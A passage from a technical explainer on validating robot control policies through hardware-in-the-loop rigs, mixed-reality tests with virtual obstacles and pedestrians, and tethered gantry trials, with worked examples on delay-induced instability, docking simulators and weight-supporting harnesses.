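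Apart from this crash, success rates differed little between the three chips, and 90% to 99% of identical episodes had the same outcome. The rest probably differed because chips round numbers differently and small differences grow as the robot moves. So engineers can't assume that a particular trial that succeeded on a desktop will succeed on the robot's computer. The simulated arm in these trials waited for each command, so the slower chip's delays didn't affect its success rate.

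A compressed model can perform almost as well as the original on a real arm. *ActQuant* (2026) reports that a compressed model succeeded in 75.0% of trials on four tasks, compared with 77.5% for the original. But Bukhari and colleagues found that models compressed with this method ran 1.25 to 1.37 times slower than the 16-bit version. That may not matter for an arm that picks up objects slowly, but a robot that has to keep its balance must react faster.

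### Menlo's shaking legs

When Menlo's engineers first ran a walking policy on Asimov's legs, the robot shook violently as soon as it started. They eventually traced the shaking to two faults that made each other worse.

The first problem was in the messages between the computer and the motors, which travel on a shared cable called a CAN bus. Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment* explains that the computer requested each motor's position in a fixed order, but the replies could arrive in a different order. Although every message was valid, the policy received a mixture of new and old positions. It reacted as if a leg had moved out of place and corrected too hard, and the resulting jolts made both legs oscillate.

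The second fault came from training. Each joint's controller has a stiffness $k$ and a damping $b$, and together with the inertia $J$ these determine the damping ratio

$$\zeta = \frac{b}{2\sqrt{kJ}}.$$

A joint with a damping ratio below 1 is underdamped, so it overshoots its target and swings back. Menlo's *Deep Dive*, a guide to matching the simulator to the hardware, explains that the simulated joints were underdamped and that the policy learned to behave the same way. On the robot, each correction overshot and prompted a larger one in the next cycle.

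The damping ratio is easy to misjudge if the calculation leaves out the leg's inertia. Menlo gives a stiffness of 65 and a damping of 5 as usable example values. With these values and a hip rotor inertia of 0.096, the ratio is almost exactly 1. If the leg makes the total inertia four times as large, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the joint overshoots.

Menlo had to correct both the policy's underdamping and the jumbled readings it received, because neither fix alone stopped the shaking. The engineers changed the software to read the motors at the intended rate and wait for the replies in the expected order. For training, they gave each group of joints the delay it has on the robot, with up to 10 milliseconds for the hips, whose readings arrive first, and none for the ankles.

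Menlo now looks for such faults before the robot moves. Its *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026) describes a test in which the robot's real firmware, the low-level software that communicates with its sensors and motors, controls a simulated body. The simulator sends raw motion-sensor signals, and the firmware has to work out from them which way is down, as it does on the robot. A program that imitates the motors waits for a random time before replying to each request, between 0.4 milliseconds, the figure in the motor's datasheet, and 2 milliseconds.

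A 2-millisecond delay adds up when the computer reads the motors one at a time. According to Menlo's *Understanding Your Simulation Environment*, the legs have 12 motorised joints and the training environment updates their readings 200 times a second, or every 5 milliseconds. If a single cable carried all the requests, 12 replies at datasheet speed would take 4.8 milliseconds, just within that interval. At 2 milliseconds each, they would take 24 milliseconds, which is longer than a policy cycle.

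Menlo lists the faults that its hardware-in-the-loop test exposes. The control loop may finish before a motor has replied, the message decoder may fail when many messages arrive at once, and the estimate of which way is down may drift when readings and calculations fall out of step. The test runs automatically when an engineer proposes a code change.

The case is convincing evidence that message timing can disrupt a learned policy, but weaker evidence of how many faults such a test catches. The shaking appeared on the real robot, and Menlo has not published a comparison of robots with and without the test. Menlo calls the method processor-in-the-loop, but specifies only that it uses the real firmware, not which processor runs it. If the firmware runs on an ordinary computer, the test would be an unusually realistic form of SIL.

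Some faults appeared only later, on hardware. Menlo's *How we achieved zero-shot sim2real for Asimov* (2026) reports that during long runs the robot's processor heated up and slowed down, which gradually made the motors respond less well. The engineers added a fan and replaced the processor's built-in CAN connection, which was faulty, with a separate chip that could store more messages. A short test on a cool processor would have missed the overheating, and a simulated CAN bus could not have revealed a fault in the real one.

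### A real safety computer and a simulated forklift

HIL can also test the system that determines whether a machine may keep working, separately from the learned policy that moves it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing* describes such a test for Halos, the company's safety system. In the example, a forklift loads a trailer while overhead cameras monitor the loading dock. The forklift may work faster while it is inside the trailer and nobody is near. If a person enters the area or the forklift leaves the trailer, the system withdraws permission and raises an alarm.

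One computer simulates the warehouse, the forklift, the people and the camera images. An IGX Thor, the industrial computer that would run the safety system in a real warehouse, receives the images over a network. Its software detects people and vehicles, combines the results from several cameras and makes the decision. The IGX Thor sends the decision back over the network to the first computer, which translates it into the signals a plant's control system uses.

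NVIDIA's HIL test runs the same software as its SIL version, which uses a single computer. If the two tests give different results, engineers can start by looking at the added computer, its settings or the network. The HIL test also includes the time needed to deliver images and decisions, which the single-computer test leaves out.

The simulated forklift drives along a fixed path and does not react to the decision, so NVIDIA states that the test validates the decision path and not the vehicle's response. If a forklift moves at 2 metres per second and the alarm comes half a second after a person appears, the forklift has travelled 1 metre by then. The test can measure that half second, but not how much farther a loaded forklift slides once it brakes, or whether it brakes at all. The images are also simulated, so a dirty lens or low sun affects the result only if someone has added it to the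 simulation.

### Real motors on a bench

A motor test bench adds real force. Engineers fix the robot's motor to a rigid mount and connect its shaft, through a torque sensor, to a second motor, the load motor. A simulator calculates the torque that the leg and body would exert on the joint at each moment, and the load motor applies it. Engineers can then test the motor through a whole simulated walk without attaching it to a robot.

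Engineers can also use benches for simpler measurements. They can send a sudden command and time how long the torque takes to appear, or raise the speed until the motor can no longer deliver the commanded torque. They can find the smallest torque that moves the joint, and repeat the tests after an hour of operation to see how heat affects the results.

The simulator in Menlo's guide assumes that one type of joint has a peak torque of 39.4 newton-metres, a maximum speed of two turns per second and a static friction of 1.3 newton-metres. A command for less than 1.3 newton-metres would not move this joint, but it would in a simulator that ignored friction. Menlo took several of its other values from datasheets and the robot's design. Engineers can check such values on a test bench before training a policy on them for thousands of simulated hours.

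A bench test misses some of the conditions inside a real robot. The bench usually draws power from the mains, so the voltage doesn't drop as it would with a low battery. Its motor sits in open air instead of inside a closed leg next to other hot motors. The bench is also dangerous, because a wrong command can spin the motor at full power or trap a hand. It needs guards and a power cut-off that works without the software under test.

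### Why delay makes a contact rig unstable

The load on a bench gets harder to imitate when the simulated robot touches something stiff. Suppose a rig has to reproduce a foot pressing on a springy floor. If the foot compresses the floor by a distance $x$, the floor should push back with a force of $-kx$, where $k$ is its stiffness. But the rig needs time to measure, calculate and move, so it applies the force with a delay $\tau$:

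$$F(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau).$$

During a short delay, the foot moves by about its speed $\dot{x}$ times $\tau$. Its earlier position was therefore $x(t-\tau) \approx x(t) - \tau\dot{x}(t)$, which gives

$$F(t) \approx -k\,x(t) + k\tau\,\dot{x}(t).$$

The first term is the correct spring force. The second acts in the direction of motion, so it speeds the foot up. A damper opposes motion with a force of $-b\dot{x}$, so the delay acts like a damper with a negative coefficient, $b = -k\tau$. The delayed force is too weak while the foot presses in and too strong while it rebounds, so the foot leaves the floor with more energy than it had when it landed.

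To stop this, the rig needs real damping greater than $k\tau$. For a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a delay of 5 milliseconds, that is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.005 = 50\ \text{N·s/m}.$$

A floor ten times as stiff would need ten times the damping or a tenth of the delay. The same calculation helps explain why late readings make a walking robot shake. A policy that pushes back harder the farther the robot leans acts like a spring, and delay reduces its damping too.

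### The German docking simulator

The German Aerospace Center has tested this effect on a rig for practising satellite docking. Two large industrial robots carry the parts that touch, and a computer simulates satellites floating freely in space. When the parts meet, a sensor measures the force. The computer calculates how the satellites would move in response and sends the new positions to the robots.

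Zebenay, Boge and colleagues (2018), in *Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator*, derived the longest delay that such a rig tolerates. If $m$ is the simulated mass, the rig becomes unstable at the delay

$$h_c = \frac{1}{\omega}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\omega b}{k}\right), \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{b^2 + \sqrt{b^4 + 4k^2m^2}}{2}}.$$

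When $\omega b$ is much smaller than $k$, this reduces to $h_c \approx b/k$, the same condition as above. For a mass of 60 kilograms, a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre, the full formula gives 49.3 milliseconds and the simple one gives 50. The two formulas diverge at longer delays because this rig's damping force is also calculated and therefore delayed, and beyond a certain delay no amount of damping makes the rig stable.

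In the experiments, one robot pushed a probe against a metal sheet at about 20 millimetres per second, with springs that limited the stiffness to about 1,066 newtons per metre. The simulated satellite had a mass of 63.2 kilograms. The researchers added different amounts of damping in software and measured the ratio of rebound speed to approach speed. A real satellite without thrusters cannot bounce off faster than it arrived, so a ratio above 1 means the rig is adding energy.

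| Damping added in software (N·s/m) | Rebound speed divided by approach speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 to 1.26 |
| 20 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| 70 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| 90 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.71 |

The results matched the prediction. Without added damping, the rig showed a physically impossible energy gain, which disappeared at 30 to 40 N·s/m. Tests with simulated masses of 5 and 500 kilograms also changed from unstable to stable as damping increased.

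The amount of damping fits less well. Zebenay and colleagues used a delay of 16 milliseconds and reported good agreement with their theory, but $k\tau$ then comes to only 17 N·s/m, about half of what the rig needed. A likely reason is that 16 milliseconds covers only part of the loop. *Modeling, Stability Analysis, and Testing of a Hybrid Docking Simulator* (Zebenay, Boge and Choukroun, 2018), which describes the same rig, gives 16 milliseconds from a command to the robot's movement and another 16 until the measured position reaches the computer. The full 32 milliseconds would give 34 N·s/m, which is within the observed range. The robot also paused for about a tenth of a second when it changed direction, which may have added energy. The practical lesson is to measure the delay around the entire loop, since calculating from the delay of one part can give half the damping that the rig needs.

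The researchers also compared the rig with a real collision. At Tohoku University in Japan, a body of the same mass floated on a cushion of air and bounced off a spring at 0.75 times its approach speed. The damping was 47.5 N·s/m, but the rig needed 90 N·s/m to produce the same rebound because part of its damping cancelled the energy added by the delay. With that damping, the rig's peak force was 4.6 newtons, close to the 5.0 newtons of the real collision. This is good evidence that a slow rig can reproduce a gentle contact, but the researchers had the real result to compare it with.

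Hard contacts are more difficult. A 60-kilogram body that hits a surface with a stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre stays in contact for only about 24 milliseconds, so the collision would be over before a loop with a 32-millisecond delay responded. In their second paper, the researchers warn that this can produce inconsistent results and damage the robots. They put springs between the robot and the docking part to lengthen the contact, but this made positioning less accurate. A walking robot's foot on concrete poses the same problem, and adding a spring would change the impact that engineers want to study.

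### False passes, false failures and what remains

The docking rig shows how a fault in the test equipment can look like a fault in the robot or hide one. Without added damping, a good docking controller might fail because the satellite bounced away too fast. Too much damping might let a poor controller pass by absorbing a bounce that would happen in space.

Processor tests can also produce both false passes and false failures. If the simulator runs on a distant machine, the network adds a delay that the real robot won't have, and that delay alone may make the simulated robot fall. Intel's *GEAR-SONIC Introduction*, a guide to running a humanoid policy, advises developers to watch the simulation on a local display because a remote one can make a correct movement look wrong. False failures waste time, and they can do harm if engineers weaken a policy's corrections to suit a slow rig and then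 put the weaker policy on the robot.

False passes are more dangerous than false failures because nobody looks for their cause. A test can pass because the simulator waited for a late command, because the imitation motors always replied in order, or because the processor had nothing else to do. On Asimov, Menlo runs a 50 Hz movement policy on the same processor as the 200 Hz motor loop, so a timing test of the policy alone would leave out the motor loop, which competes with it for processor time.

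Engineers can check a rig before relying on its results. They can send a signal around the loop without the policy and time its return, introduce a fault that the test should catch, or reproduce a case with a known answer, as the docking researchers did with the floating body. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm*, review studies that compared cars' results on such rigs with their results on real roads. They conclude that how well the results transfer still depends on the rig and scenario. A rig that has proved accurate for slow walking therefore needs a new check before engineers use it to test jumping.

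Testing on a sound rig greatly reduces the risk that the robot will miss deadlines, run out of memory, mix up its messages or demand more torque than its motors can deliver. It can also show that a safety computer gives the right signal in time. These results apply only to the processor, motors and software versions tested, at the load and temperature used, so another robot with a looser gear or a worse cable may behave differently.

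Most physical risks remain after HIL testing because the complete robot has not yet moved. The simulator still calculates how the body bends, how well the floor grips and how people behave, so an error in those calculations affects a HIL test as much as a SIL test. A bench test also cannot show whether a cable will catch on a knee or whether a loaded robot will slide after its stop signal.

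## Can a real robot be tested against simulated people and obstacles?

A complete robot can move through an empty room while its software receives simulated sensor data that contains people and shelves. The robot's motors and joints and the floor are real, but nobody is in danger if it walks into a virtual worker. The test predicts how the robot will behave near a real worker only if the simulated data resembles real sensor data and the virtual worker behaves like a person. Researchers have measured in some detail how closely the sensor data matches, but they have little evidence about how realistically virtual people behave.

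### Replacing the scene or adding to it

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a simulator replaces all the data from the robot's cameras and distance sensors with simulated data. In a mixed-reality test, the simulator generates only selected objects, and another program adds them to the real sensor data.

Developers don't use these names consistently. The tests labeled HIL in *E2E-Fly* are vehicle-in-the-loop tests in this sense, because a real drone flies while a simulator renders the camera view from the drone's measured position. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and noted that such labels do not specify which parts of a test are real.

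Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built both arrangements around a small car. Four infrared cameras at the corners of the track locate reflective markers on the car 100 times a second. The simulator moves a virtual car to the same position and calculates what its sensors would measure there. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, these readings go straight to the driving software. In a mixed-reality test, a program first combines them with the real readings. For each pixel of the camera image, it calculates

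$$m = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the real colour, $v$ is the simulated colour and $\alpha$ is 1 where a virtual object covers the pixel and 0 where none does. For the lidar, which measures distances with light, the program keeps the smaller of the real and simulated distances, since a near object hides a far one. The driving software then sends its commands to the real car over Wi-Fi, the car moves, and the infrared cameras measure its new position.

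The camera formula always puts the virtual object in front, even if a real pillar should hide it. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) avoids this on a full-size car by comparing the virtual object's distance with a stereo camera's distance measurements. It also calculates the object's shadow from the time of day, the car's location and the weather.

### Keeping the virtual object in place

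The simulator needs the robot's position and heading at the moment the real camera takes its picture. If the robot is turning at 90 degrees per second and the simulator uses a heading that is 50 milliseconds old, the heading is off by 4.5 degrees, and a virtual box 2 metres away appears about 16 centimetres to one side of its proper place. The error changes with the robot's turning speed, so the box seems to slide across the floor as the robot speeds up and slows down in the turn.

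The small car's sensors delivered 20 images a second, which left 50 milliseconds for each cycle. Tracking took about 10 milliseconds, rendering 12.5 and the driving software 15 to 20, and the car received a new command every 50.5 milliseconds. A robot that relies on another computer to add virtual objects to its images also depends on the network. In *Communication Efficient Robotic Mixed Reality with Gaussian Splatting Cross-Layer Optimization* (2025), a mobile robot uploads its camera images to a server, which adds the objects.

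Accurate tracking does not guarantee that virtual obstacles line up with real ones in the camera image. Lambertenghi and colleagues used tracking to measure a known distance of 240 millimetres, with an average error of 0.4 millimetres. They then compared the outlines of real obstacles with those of virtual copies in the same positions, dividing the area the two outlines shared by the total area they covered. At 1.6 metres, this ratio was 0.68 for a single obstacle in the centre but only 0.29 for a pair placed to the left and right, probably because the simulator did not reproduce the real lens's distortion. A test in which people step in from the side would therefore need its own alignment check.

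### The same drive in four kinds of test

The 2025 study compared software-in-the-loop (SIL), vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and real tests of two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network, trained on real images from 50 laps of one room, that turns camera images into driving commands. The modular system finds obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, plans a path around them and follows it.

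Both systems had to stay in a lane and steer around stationary obstacles. The easy layout had obstacles on straight stretches, while the harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third layout was in a different room, with an unfamiliar background and floor. Of the study's 311 runs, 126 tested driving and the rest measured the car's motion or its sensor data separately. A driving run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

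| Layout and driving system | Real | SIL | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, end-to-end | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, modular | 4 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
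| New room, modular | 0 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

A team that tried only the easy layout would have concluded that all four tests agree. In the harder layout, relying on SIL would have led the team to reject an end-to-end system that worked and approve a modular system that failed half its real runs.

The end-to-end system failed just as often in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, even though the real car was moving, so the simulated images were probably the cause. On a standard similarity score, where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The high mixed-reality score is expected, since most of each image is real, which is also why the method worked for a network trained on real images.

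In the new room, the end-to-end system left the lane in every real run. It passed in SIL, most likely because the simulation did not reproduce the unfamiliar surroundings that made the network fail. The mixed-reality test included those surroundings because they were in the real camera image.

Failure counts can agree even when the failures differ, so the researchers also compared the paths. They used the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. For the end-to-end system in the harder layout, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in SIL, 3.55 in vehicle-in-the-loop and 0.30 in mixed reality, on a track about 4 metres across. In mixed reality, the modular system collided at the same place as in the real runs, though its path still differed from the real one by 0.84 metres. In vehicle-in-the-loop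 testing, it failed at a different obstacle.

### Tracing the failures to perception

To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the exact obstacle positions. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight SIL runs, and the difference between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planner and the car could therefore handle the layout, but the detector had failed to detect the obstacles in time. This problem had not appeared in SIL because the lidar data there was too clean.

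The same experiment was not possible with the end-to-end system, which has no separate detector to bypass. Most learned policies that work directly from images have the same problem. A mixed-reality test can show that such a policy fails, but engineers have to change the images to find out what triggers the failure.

The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate. With the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% farther than the real car, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. These errors probably had little effect on the driving runs because the software kept measuring the car's position and correcting its course. They could matter more for a walking robot, since a weak push from one leg can make it fall before the next correction. The finding that perception mattered more than motion may therefore not hold for legged robots.

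Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed most of the motion errors, as one would expect when the same car drives in both tests. But the car took about 23 centimetres to stop, compared with 18 in the real test. At 0.43 metres per second, an extra delay of about a tenth of a second would be enough to explain the difference.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. That probability is under 1% for the end-to-end system in the harder layout, which had five failures in SIL and none in real runs. It is about 8% for the modular system's four real failures against none in SIL, and 10% for the three against none in the new room. The real and mixed-reality tests each had four failures in eight runs, but this match is weak evidence that the mixed-reality test reproduced the real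 fault, because four in eight is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The matching location of the collisions is better evidence.

The set-up was also simpler than most workplaces. The car was small, the obstacles stood still and the tracks were short. All the driving software ran on a workstation, even in the real runs, so none of the four tests included the delays of an onboard computer, which hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) tests measure. The modular system took its position from the infrared cameras, so it was never tested with errors from estimating its own position. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect tests with full-size vehicles and better simulators to disagree in similar ways, but by different amounts.

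A team would need similar comparisons on more robots before it could assume that mixed-reality results transfer. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 28 studies that used vehicle-in-the-loop tests on the road and 21 that used mixed reality. They warn that using real equipment does not by itself show that a test matches reality, and they call for paired simulated and physical runs, with a count of how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

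### Virtual jaywalkers and a full-size car

Shen and colleagues inserted virtual pedestrians into the camera images of a two-seater electric car. When the car reached a set point, a pedestrian stepped into the road and followed a fixed path. A modular system hit the pedestrian in 12.5% of runs, and a network trained to imitate human drivers did so in 87.5%. The network tended to brake late, which it had seldom done in tests on recorded data.

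The ranking changed when a wall hid the pedestrian until the last moment. The modular system collided in 96% of runs and the network in 58%. A human driver who watched the same altered video on a screen collided in only one run (8%), so most of these collisions were avoidable.

To check the method, the researchers placed a real obstacle in front of the car and then replaced it with a virtual copy. The modular system stopped in time in both cases, but its stopping positions were 1.09 metres apart on average. A car that stops half a metre short of a virtual pedestrian might therefore have hit a real one. The researchers used stationary obstacles for this check because repeating the jaywalking runs with real pedestrians would have been dangerous.

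The blending also slowed the car's reactions by 72 to 98 milliseconds, about a fifth of the total delay between image and command. At 2 metres per second, the modular system's normal speed, 98 milliseconds adds about 20 centimetres to the stopping distance, enough to turn a near miss into a false failure.

### From vehicles to robots that touch things

Drones and wheeled robots suit these methods because their main task in such tests is to avoid objects. *FlightGoggles* (2019), an early system, combined a drone's real motion with rendered camera images. In *VirTooS* (2026), a simulator mirrored a real wheeled robot in a virtual environment, where it avoided three virtual robots. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an arena where small robots receive sensor data from simulated city traffic.

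Robot arms and humanoids also have to touch things, but virtual objects exert no force. A gripper that closes on a virtual tote meets no resistance and has no weight to lift, and a humanoid that brushes against a virtual worker gets no push that could upset its balance. A rig could supply the missing force, but it would face the same stability problem as the satellite docking simulator.

A good compromise for the warehouse robot is to use real objects for everything it touches and virtual ones for everything it should avoid. It can carry a real, full tote along a real aisle while a virtual worker steps out from behind a shelf. Engineers can then measure effects that no bench test shows, such as how far the loaded robot sways or slides when it stops. They can repeat the encounter dozens of times, moving the virtual worker a little closer each time.

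### Why a virtual person cannot stand in for a real one

A virtual person moves as a developer or a recording dictates. Many simulators use the social force model, which treats a pedestrian rather like a particle:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \frac{v_0\,\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{v}}{T} + \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i.$$

The first term steers the pedestrian's velocity $\mathbf{v}$ towards a preferred speed $v_0$ in the direction $\mathbf{e}$ of the destination, over a time $T$. Each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a push away from a nearby person or obstacle. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) uses this model with random destinations and lifelike walking animations, and claims that the result closely mirrors real crowds. But neither the destinations nor the animations model how a person reacts to an approaching robot. Real workers may stop to watch the robot,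 test whether it will give way, or step back into its path while looking at a phone. If a team trains and tests a policy with this model, the test relies on the same assumptions about people as the training.

Replaying recordings of real pedestrians avoids invented behaviour, but the recorded people cannot respond to the robot. *SocNavBench* (2021) describes a test system that uses such recordings and acknowledges this limitation. Reactions matter most in a narrow aisle, where a robot and a worker who both step to the same side have to adjust to each other. People also differ, and *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) pointed out that developers of robotic co-workers would have to model many different humans and repeat the learning for each.

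Researchers can also put a real person into the simulation. The person meets the robot in virtual reality while staying physically out of its reach, and motion tracking can add the person's movements to the robot's sensor data. The person can react to the robot, but perhaps not as they would beside a real machine. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on this. In one, people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality. If that holds in a warehouse, a virtual trial would overestimate the distance workers keep and so underestimate the danger. Another experiment found that this kind of difference shrank over time.

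Dallas and colleagues had 28 people guard computer servers with the help of small patrol robots. Half of the participants worked in real buildings and half in an on-screen copy. The two groups differed in workload, strategy and the kind of trust they placed in the robots. The sample was small and the robots posed little danger, so the study is better evidence about teamwork than about physical safety. Direct evidence is also scarce in driving research. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 12 dealt with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and only one measured how human participants' behaviour differed between real and virtual settings.

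A test with a virtual person can support a conditional claim, for example that the robot stops in time if someone steps out 2 metres ahead at walking pace. It cannot show how often workers will do that or what they will do next.

### Risks removed and hazards added

Mixed-reality tests reduce the risk that a robot will overlook an obstacle because of real lighting, backgrounds or sensor noise, or that it will brake too late once its real body is moving. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests reduce only the risks that come from the robot's motion, because their sensor data is as artificial as in SIL. Both kinds of test cover only the encounters the team has programmed.

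The tests also create a risk of real collisions. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the policy receives no data about the real room, so it cannot avoid a technician who walks in. In a mixed-reality test, a virtual object can hide a real person. If a virtual crate appears 2 metres away and a technician stands 3 metres away in the same direction, the blending program keeps the crate in the sensor data and removes the technician. The robot may also hit a real wall while avoiding a virtual worker.

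The protective stop therefore has to use sensor data that the simulator has not altered, and people have to stay out of the robot's reach, as in a caged trial. Shen and colleagues closed off their test area with cones and tape, kept a safety driver at the wheel and posted a lookout outside the car.

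## What do tethered trials show, and how can the tether mislead?

A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power, so developers usually hang a legged robot from a gantry, a frame with an overhead rope, before they run a new policy on it. The rope lets the robot fail many times without breaking. But the rope can also carry some of the robot's weight and pull on its body, so a robot may walk well on the rope and fall without it. A robot may also thrash about while hanging in the air when it would have stood still on the floor.

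### The first powered run

AgiBot's *Custom Motion Control Development and Deployment Guide* describes how a developer first runs their own policy on the company's A2 humanoid. The developer suspends the robot, switches off the built-in walking controller and powers the joints with very low stiffness, so that a person can still move the legs by hand. Low stiffness also means that a joint that turns the wrong way twitches weakly instead of kicking. For example, a joint half a radian from its target angle produces 100 newton-metres of torque at a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, but only 10 at a stiffness of 20.

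Next, the developer stiffens the joints into a standing pose, lowers the robot until both feet are on the floor and the rope is slack, and steadies it. The policy takes over only after these steps. The joystick has no effect until the developer presses one more button, and someone keeps a charged emergency-stop handset ready throughout. According to AgiBot's *2.1 Startup Guide*, the hook comes off the smaller X2 once the robot is standing stably.

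Low stiffness helps only until the policy starts, because a policy trained with stiff joints can't balance on soft ones. Similarly, a torque limit may block the hard push that would have prevented a fall. A team can begin with a low limit, but it has to restore the trained settings before removing the rope, so that the robot is still protected during its first run at full strength.

Unitree's *Guidelines for Installation and Use of Protective Brackets/ Ropes*, written for four-legged robots, describes two ways to use a protective frame. For tests of individual joints, a short rope holds the robot high enough that its straightened legs cannot reach the floor. For walking tests, two long ropes hang slack and stop the robot's body about 20 centimetres above the ground if it falls.

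A slack rope barely affects how the robot moves, but it catches the robot with a jolt. If a 50-kilogram humanoid drops 30 centimetres before the rope tightens, it is moving at 2.4 metres per second. If the rope and frame then give by 5 centimetres, they must pull with an average force of about 3,400 newtons to stop it, seven times the robot's weight. A frame that easily supports the robot's weight may still tip over when the robot falls.

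Manuals differ on where the helper should stand. The *H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, which sells Unitree robots, requires an operator to support the H1 humanoid by the frame's rope while it stands up. The company's *H2 User Manual*, for another full-size humanoid, requires everyone to keep clear during start-up. The University of Melbourne warns users of its robot dog that the limbs may flail if start-up fails and that restraining them is dangerous. A helper can satisfy all three by holding the rope from beyond the reach of the limbs, if a second person has the stop button.

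### The same step for drones and arms

Jiang and colleagues describe an indoor drone arena of 7 by 7 by 4 metres, where 16 cameras track the aircraft. A net around the arena affects the flight only if the drone hits it, whereas a tether adds weight as the drone climbs and pulls it sideways when it drifts.

For an arm on a test stand, engineers instead limit the torque, the speed and the hardness of the objects within reach. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) describes a robot that pushes objects and measures the contact with force and touch sensors. The researchers included force in the training reward and added a corrective movement in response to contact force, which greatly reduced impacts. Engineers often run an arm without its tool at first, which is a sensible precaution but hides the full load on the motors, as a tight rope does for a walking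 robot.

### What the real body reveals

When a suspended robot moves its legs, all its motors, gears and cables work together for the first time. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) used such movements to correct the simulated models of three robots. The researchers held the body still, recorded the joints as the legs moved in the air, and adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the recordings. This gave them each joint's friction, damping, inertia and zero-angle error, plus one delay for the whole robot. They needed the complete robot to measure the delay and the zero-angle error, because in their bench test of a single motor the delay was negligible and the zero-angle error had no effect.

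Floor contact introduces problems that a robot hanging with its legs in the air doesn't face. Each step jolts the motion sensor and adds noise to its readings, the soles may slip or stick, and the motors heat up from holding the robot's weight. Engineers can see how much of this happens in ordinary use only when the feet carry the full load.

### A robot with 40% of its weight carried

Suppose a hoist pulls on a 50-kilogram humanoid with a constant force equal to 40% of its weight. The rope is 1.5 metres long and attached near the centre of mass, 0.9 metres above the floor, and the hoist is directly above the ankles. For small leans, the centre of mass accelerates at

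$$\ddot{x} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{g}{h}\,(x-p) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{g}{L}\,x.$$

Here $x$ is how far the centre of mass is in front of the ankles, $p$ is the point under the foot where the floor's force acts, $\alpha$ is the share of the weight that the rope carries, $h$ is the height of the centre of mass, $L$ is the length of the rope and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the tipping effect of the robot's lean, which the rope weakens by taking load off the feet. The second term is the rope's pull back towards the hoist. The robot can move $p$ forward by up to 12 centimetres by pressing with its toes.

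| | No support | 40% carried |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the feet | 490 N | 294 N |
| Sideways force at which the feet slip (friction coefficient 0.6) | 294 N | 177 N |
| Farthest lean the ankles can hold | 12 cm | 20 cm |
| Time for a small lean to double | 0.40 s | 0.66 s |
| Sudden push the ankles can absorb without a step | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Heat in the motors that hold the body up | 100% | 36% |

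The supported robot can lean 15 centimetres forward and recover using only its ankles. Without the rope, it would have to take a quick step or fall, but on the gantry this near-fall looks like ordinary walking. The motors also run cooler because a lighter load requires less torque, and their heat falls with the square of the torque. An hour on a tight rope is therefore poor evidence that the motors can work for an hour without it.

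Carrying part of the robot's weight on the tether makes some conditions harder. The robot's mass is unchanged, so it needs the same horizontal force to speed up or brake, but its feet slip at a lower force. A slip on the gantry may therefore be a false failure. If the hoist lags 30 centimetres behind the walking robot, the rope also pulls it back with about 39 newtons. The tolerance for a sudden push stays the same in this example because the ankles can apply less torque when the feet carry less load, which cancels the help from the rope. A shorter rope would raise that tolerance and a longer one would lower it.

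Some gantries remove part of the balance problem. In *Analysis of Harpy's Constrained Trotting and Jumping Maneuver* (2025), a study of a robot with legs and thrusters, a frame prevents the robot from moving sideways, turning or tipping to the side. This is useful for studying forward motion, but a successful jump in the frame is no evidence that the robot would stay upright without it.

### Robots that come to depend on the harness

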